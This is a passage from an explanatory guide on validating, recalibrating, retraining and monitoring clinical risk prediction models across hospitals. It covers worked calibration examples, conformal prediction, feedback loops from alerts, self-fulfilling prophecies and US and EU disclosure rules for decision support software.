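The hospital should calculate AUROC only for the wards that will use the model, because including patients who are easy to rank would raise it. To check calibration, it groups patients by predicted risk and counts how many in each group had the outcome. Suppose three hospitals test the same model and get these results:

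| Predicted risk | Observed at hospital N | Observed at hospital Q | Observed at hospital R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 47% | 15% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 3% | 8% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |

At hospital N, the odds of the outcome are about half the predicted odds in every group. At hospital Q, the predictions are too high for the highest-risk patients and too low for the lowest-risk. At hospital R, the model ranks patients in the wrong order.

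### Resetting the threshold

Suppose hospital N's trade-off between missed cases and false alarms implies an alert threshold of 10%. The hospital can halve the odds of every prediction and keep the threshold at 10%, or leave the predictions alone and raise the threshold to about 18%. The same patients get alerts either way, but only the first option gives clinicians a correct risk.

Some models, including Epic's, give a score that is not a probability. The hospital then has to find the score at which the observed risk reaches 10%. Suppose 22 of the 100 patients who score 30 or more have the outcome, and 18 of the 300 who score from 20 to 29 do. The patients with scores in the twenties have a risk of only 6%, so alerts for them do more harm than good by the hospital's own standard, and the threshold should be about 30. A threshold of 20 may look right because the PPV for everyone with a score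 of at least 20 is 40 in 400, or 10%, but that figure includes the higher-risk group.

### Which update repairs which problem

The two simplest updates use the formula

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An intercept update changes only *a* and keeps *b* at 1. Hospital N needs *a* = −0.69, which halves the odds. Recalibration changes both numbers. At hospital Q, *a* = −0.42 and *b* = 0.7 turn a predicted risk of 60% into 47% and one of 1% into about 3%. Neither update changes the order of the patients, so neither can improve AUROC or help hospital R.

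Fine-tuning starts from the existing model and adjusts its weights on local data. Retraining fits the model from scratch, possibly with new predictors.

| Update | Local data needed | Can repair | Cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Enough outcomes to estimate the overall rate | Risks that are all too high or too low by the same factor in odds | Risks that are too extreme, or a wrong ranking |
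| Recalibration | Enough outcomes at both high and low predicted risk | Risks that are too extreme or too close together | A wrong ranking |
| Fine-tuning | Outcomes and all the model's predictors | Predictors whose relation to the outcome has changed | A bad label |
| Retraining | The most outcomes, with all old and new predictors | The same, and missing predictors that the hospital records | A bad label |

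Refitting a model on too few patients can do more harm than good. Otokiti and colleagues report that the usual advice is not to update the model if the sample is small, and to correct for prevalence if the last update was recent. With a large sample or after a long gap, the whole model can be refitted. Whether a sample is large enough depends mostly on the number of outcomes. Elayan and colleagues calculated that a model with seven predictors needed 33,123 patients because 0.21% of patients had the outcome. That is about 70 outcomes, which a hospital with a prevalence of 10% would observe in 700 patients.

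Fine-tuning a model can sometimes take less data than training a new one. Youssef and colleagues cite a general model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with a small amount of data from the first weeks of the pandemic. For Epic's sepsis model, however, the benefit of local retraining is still unclear.

Hospital R should find out why the ranking is wrong before it retrains the model. Its staff may send the patients in the top group straight to intensive care, where few of them die. A model retrained on those outcomes would predict a low risk of death for these patients, as the pneumonia models did for patients with asthma.

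### Data from several hospitals or from one

Training on data from several hospitals provides more patients, but some may not resemble those at the hospital that will use the model. Elayan and colleagues studied this trade-off with earlier and more recent patients in one Swedish registry, and they say the same reasoning applies to different places. Earlier records could help after a partial change in case mix. After a complete change, a model that included them did no better than one trained on recent patients alone, even when the records were weighted by similarity to recent patients. Both models had a calibration slope of 0.77 with too few recent patients and 0.94 with enough, so more data from elsewhere would not have made up for the shortage of relevant patients.

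The best measured evidence for training a model elsewhere and then adapting it locally comes from the Stanford foundation model. When it was trained further on local records in Toronto and Boston, its average AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 higher than that of conventional models trained only on local data. But the model's original training data came from a single institution, so this is not evidence that training on data from several hospitals is better than training on data from one.

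A model trained on pooled data can also learn to recognise each hospital and use that hospital's prevalence as a shortcut, as the X-ray network did. Developers can make this shortcut less useful by giving each hospital its own intercept. A new hospital then has to estimate its intercept from local outcomes, so it still needs a silent run.

### Judging a move without local outcomes

Collecting outcomes takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to judge a model from the new hospital's predictors alone. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, use conformal prediction, which predicts a set of possible outcomes for each patient instead of a single outcome. The sets should contain the true outcome for a chosen share of patients (the coverage), such as 90%.

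A common version works as follows:

1. The developer trains a model at the first hospital and applies it to other patients there.
2. For each of these patients, the developer notes the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose that this probability was at least 0.3 for 90% of them.
3. For a new patient, the set includes every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 0.3. A patient with a 10% risk of death gets the set "survives". One with a 40% risk gets "survives or dies", which means that the model cannot tell.

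The 90% holds only if new patients resemble the earlier ones. To move the model to a new hospital, the developer trains a second model to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. If the hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients and the second model estimates an 80% chance that a patient from the first hospital came from the new one, that patient counts 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times in step 2. If the new hospital has more patients who are hard to predict, the cut-off might fall from 0.3 to 0.15. A patient with a 20% risk of death would then also get both outcomes.

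The weighting corrects only for case-mix shift, because it assumes that P(*Y* | *X*) is the same at both hospitals. It also requires overlap, because no weight can make up for a type of patient missing from the first hospital's data.

Tuwani and Beam tested the method on pairs of US hospitals, using intensive care records. The second and third columns give the share of tests in which coverage fell below 90%.

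| Prediction | Failures without weights | Failures with weights | Average set without weights | Average set with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% | 5% | 1.31 outcomes | 1.64 outcomes |
| Eight types of illness | 78% | 27% | 4.85 labels | 6.81 labels |
| Remaining days in intensive care | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

Tuwani and Beam take the fall in failures as a sign that most of the shift was in P(*X*). This is weak evidence, because wider sets contain the true outcome more often whatever the cause of the shift. The wide sets also limit the method's use. If every set for death contains one or two outcomes, an average of 1.64 means that 64% of patients got "survives or dies". A range of 34 days is too wide to help in planning beds. Coverage is also an average over all patients, and for predictions of the remaining stay it was still too low when measured separately for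 ethnic groups.

The method is therefore more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. If most prediction sets contain every outcome, the hospital can reject the model without further testing. If the sets are narrow, the hospital still needs local outcome data to check that P(*Y* | *X*) is the same.

### Monitoring after the alerts begin

To monitor its records without waiting for outcomes, a hospital can train the same second model to tell this month's patients from those in the silent run. The recorded predictors look the same if the AUROC is near 0.5 and have changed if it is higher. Staff can also track the share of missing values and the share of patients with an alert. Tracking alerts would have revealed the rise in sepsis alerts at the German community hospital.

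These checks show that the data have changed, but not that the predictions have become worse. In Tuwani and Beam's data, the second model distinguished between hospitals with an average AUROC of 0.94. Moving a model between hospitals worsened predictions of death in 87% of tests, but worsened predictions of remaining length of stay in only 58%. The checks also can't detect a change in risk among patients whose records look the same, so the hospital still has to repeat the full validation with outcomes.

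A hospital can use data to decide how often to retrain a model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017, and the simulation covered the next six years. Its average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months, and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Retraining every three months instead of every six therefore did not improve AUROC.

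The model that was never retrained had a higher AUROC in the simulation than on its training data (0.860), but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have thought the model was improving. The model's performance declined mainly between 2020 and 2022, so a hospital also needs a way to react to sudden changes between scheduled updates.

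### How a useful alert spoils its own test

Predictions in a simulation cannot affect anyone's care, but a hospital that acts on a model's alerts changes the outcomes it will later use to judge the model. Suppose the hypothetical model with four risk levels flags everyone whose risk is at least 20%, and early treatment prevents half of the expected cases among them.

| Per 1,000 patients | Silent run | Alerts switched on |
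|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged, with the outcome | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Three measures of performance get worse because the alerts prevent 40 cases, even though the model predicts risk as well as it did before. The only measure that does not change is the share of unflagged patients who stay free of the outcome, which remains 97.5% because the alerts did not affect their care.

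Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. Let *e* be the change that the alerts cause in the overall rate of the outcome, here from 10% to 6%, or −0.04. Then

- corrected PPV = observed PPV − *e* / share flagged = 0.20 + 0.04 / 0.20 = 40%
- corrected sensitivity = 1 − share of all patients who are unflagged and have the outcome / (observed rate − *e*) = 1 − 0.02 / 0.10 = 80%

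In simulations where alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was about 40% too low and the uncorrected PPV about 65% too low, in relative terms. The corrected values were close to the true ones.

*e* is hard to estimate. Comparing the rate with the silent run works only if nothing else has changed. Otherwise, the hospital has to know how many more patients get treatment because of the alerts and how much the treatment helps them. In the example, all 200 flagged patients get early treatment they would otherwise have missed, and it lowers their average risk by 20 percentage points. An estimate of 15 points would give a corrected PPV of 35%, and an estimate of 25 points would give 45%. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit sepsis scores that update every 15 minutes.

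Retraining on these outcomes without a correction would lower the predicted risk to 30% for the top group and 10% for the second group. With the threshold still at 20%, the second group would lose its alerts, and 20 of those 100 patients would have the outcome instead of 10. The next retraining would restore their predicted risk to 20% and bring the alerts back. The second group's alerts could keep turning off and on with each retraining, even though neither the hospital's patients nor the treatment had changed.

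The fourth version of the Scottish admission model was trained on data from a period when general practitioners could already see the third version's scores. They might have acted on those scores, so the old model may have influenced the new training data.

Hospitals have several ways to limit the damage:

- They can hide the alerts for a random sample of patients. This gives clean outcomes, but Ansari and colleagues note that it becomes hard to defend once the alert is part of standard care. It is easier to defend for an alert whose benefit nobody has shown.
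- They can give less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. The drawback is that these are mostly high-risk patients, about whom the model most needs data.
- They can train a model to predict risk under a stated treatment, which requires trial data or strong assumptions about how doctors chose.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also advises recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If a model seems to overestimate risk and clinicians usually follow its recommendations, its alerts may be helping to prevent the outcomes it predicts. The alerts cannot explain much of the error when clinicians rarely follow them.

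### How a harmful model can confirm itself

The opposite problem arises when a hospital withholds treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital reserves the therapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get it, even though their tumours respond best to radiation.

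Suppose there are 100 patients of each type, and all of them used to get the therapy.

| Alive after six months | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, AUROC could increase by more than 0.1 in harmful cases like this, even when treatment effects were not extreme.

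A change in AUROC can mean that a model is helping or harming patients, depending on who got treatment before and who gets it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive this result for a model with a single yes-or-no predictor, assuming the mix of patients stays the same.

| Before the model | With the model, treat those with | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | The best outlook | Harm | Benefit |
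| No one treated | The best outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | The highest risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | The highest risk | Harm | Benefit |

They recommend the table only for looking back at a model that a hospital adopted without a proper test. Real models have many predictors, and doctors rarely treat everyone or no one.

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check reveals a problem, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survive. But a hospital could easily misinterpret this and recalibrate the model to 20%, which would make the decision to withhold treatment look even better justified.

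Unchanged calibration does not show that a model is helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not improved anyone's outcome. Either the same patients get treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference to those whose care changed. With more predictors than in their setting, patients who share a predicted risk may respond differently to treatment, so calibration could also stay the same while some patients gain and others lose.

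Repeated retraining can make a harmful rule permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts whether patients will survive on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on these patients.

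*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that this knowledge is lost even when the prediction was right. If a patient would have died with or without ECMO, withholding it did not change the outcome, but no one can tell from the death whether ECMO would have worked.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial to find out whether a model helps. Researchers randomly choose which caregivers have access to the model, then compare patients' outcomes rather than judging the model by how accurate its predictions look. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials but warn that they can take years, by which time the model may need an update and another trial.

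### What developers have to disclose

A hospital can do most of these checks itself, but it needs the developer to tell it how the label was defined and which patients the model was trained on. In the United States, the main disclosure rule came from the certification programme for health record software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that, by the end of 2024, developers had to give users a plain-language description of each decision support tool, covering its output, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and training and test data. A hospital could use this description to notice, for example, that a score meant to find patients with medical need predicted spending instead.

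A new rule published on 28 October 2026 removes all of these disclosure duties for decision support from 28 December, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). It also removes the requirement for developers to manage the risks of predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the programme, describes the change in its *HTI-5 Final Rule* as a way to reduce costs for developers and support innovation. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision support rules unchanged, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports.

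Hospitals will now depend more on their contracts with developers. A contract can require the developer to state the label's exact definition, the hospitals and years in the training data, and the date of every update. It can also give the hospital access to raw scores for silent runs. Small hospitals are less able than large ones to negotiate such terms, and less likely to have staff who can test a model.

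Some legal duties remain, and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check their obligations under nondiscrimination laws and any applicable Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements. US law exempts some decision support software from FDA regulation as a medical device. One condition, which the FDA interprets in its guidance on decision support, is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves. Software that meets the conditions does not need FDA review, so a hospital cannot assume that the agency has checked a model's performance.

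The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Developers will have to use training data suited to the setting where the system will operate and state its intended purpose and accuracy. But the EU has postponed these requirements, and they do not include a separate test at every hospital that buys a system.

Regulators also pay more attention to whether a model stays accurate than to what happens to patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed FDA principles on machine learning and a European Medicines Agency paper on AI in the development and use of medicines. Both documents call for monitoring models after they go into use, but mainly for predictive performance, and the radiotherapy model would have passed a check of its AUROC.
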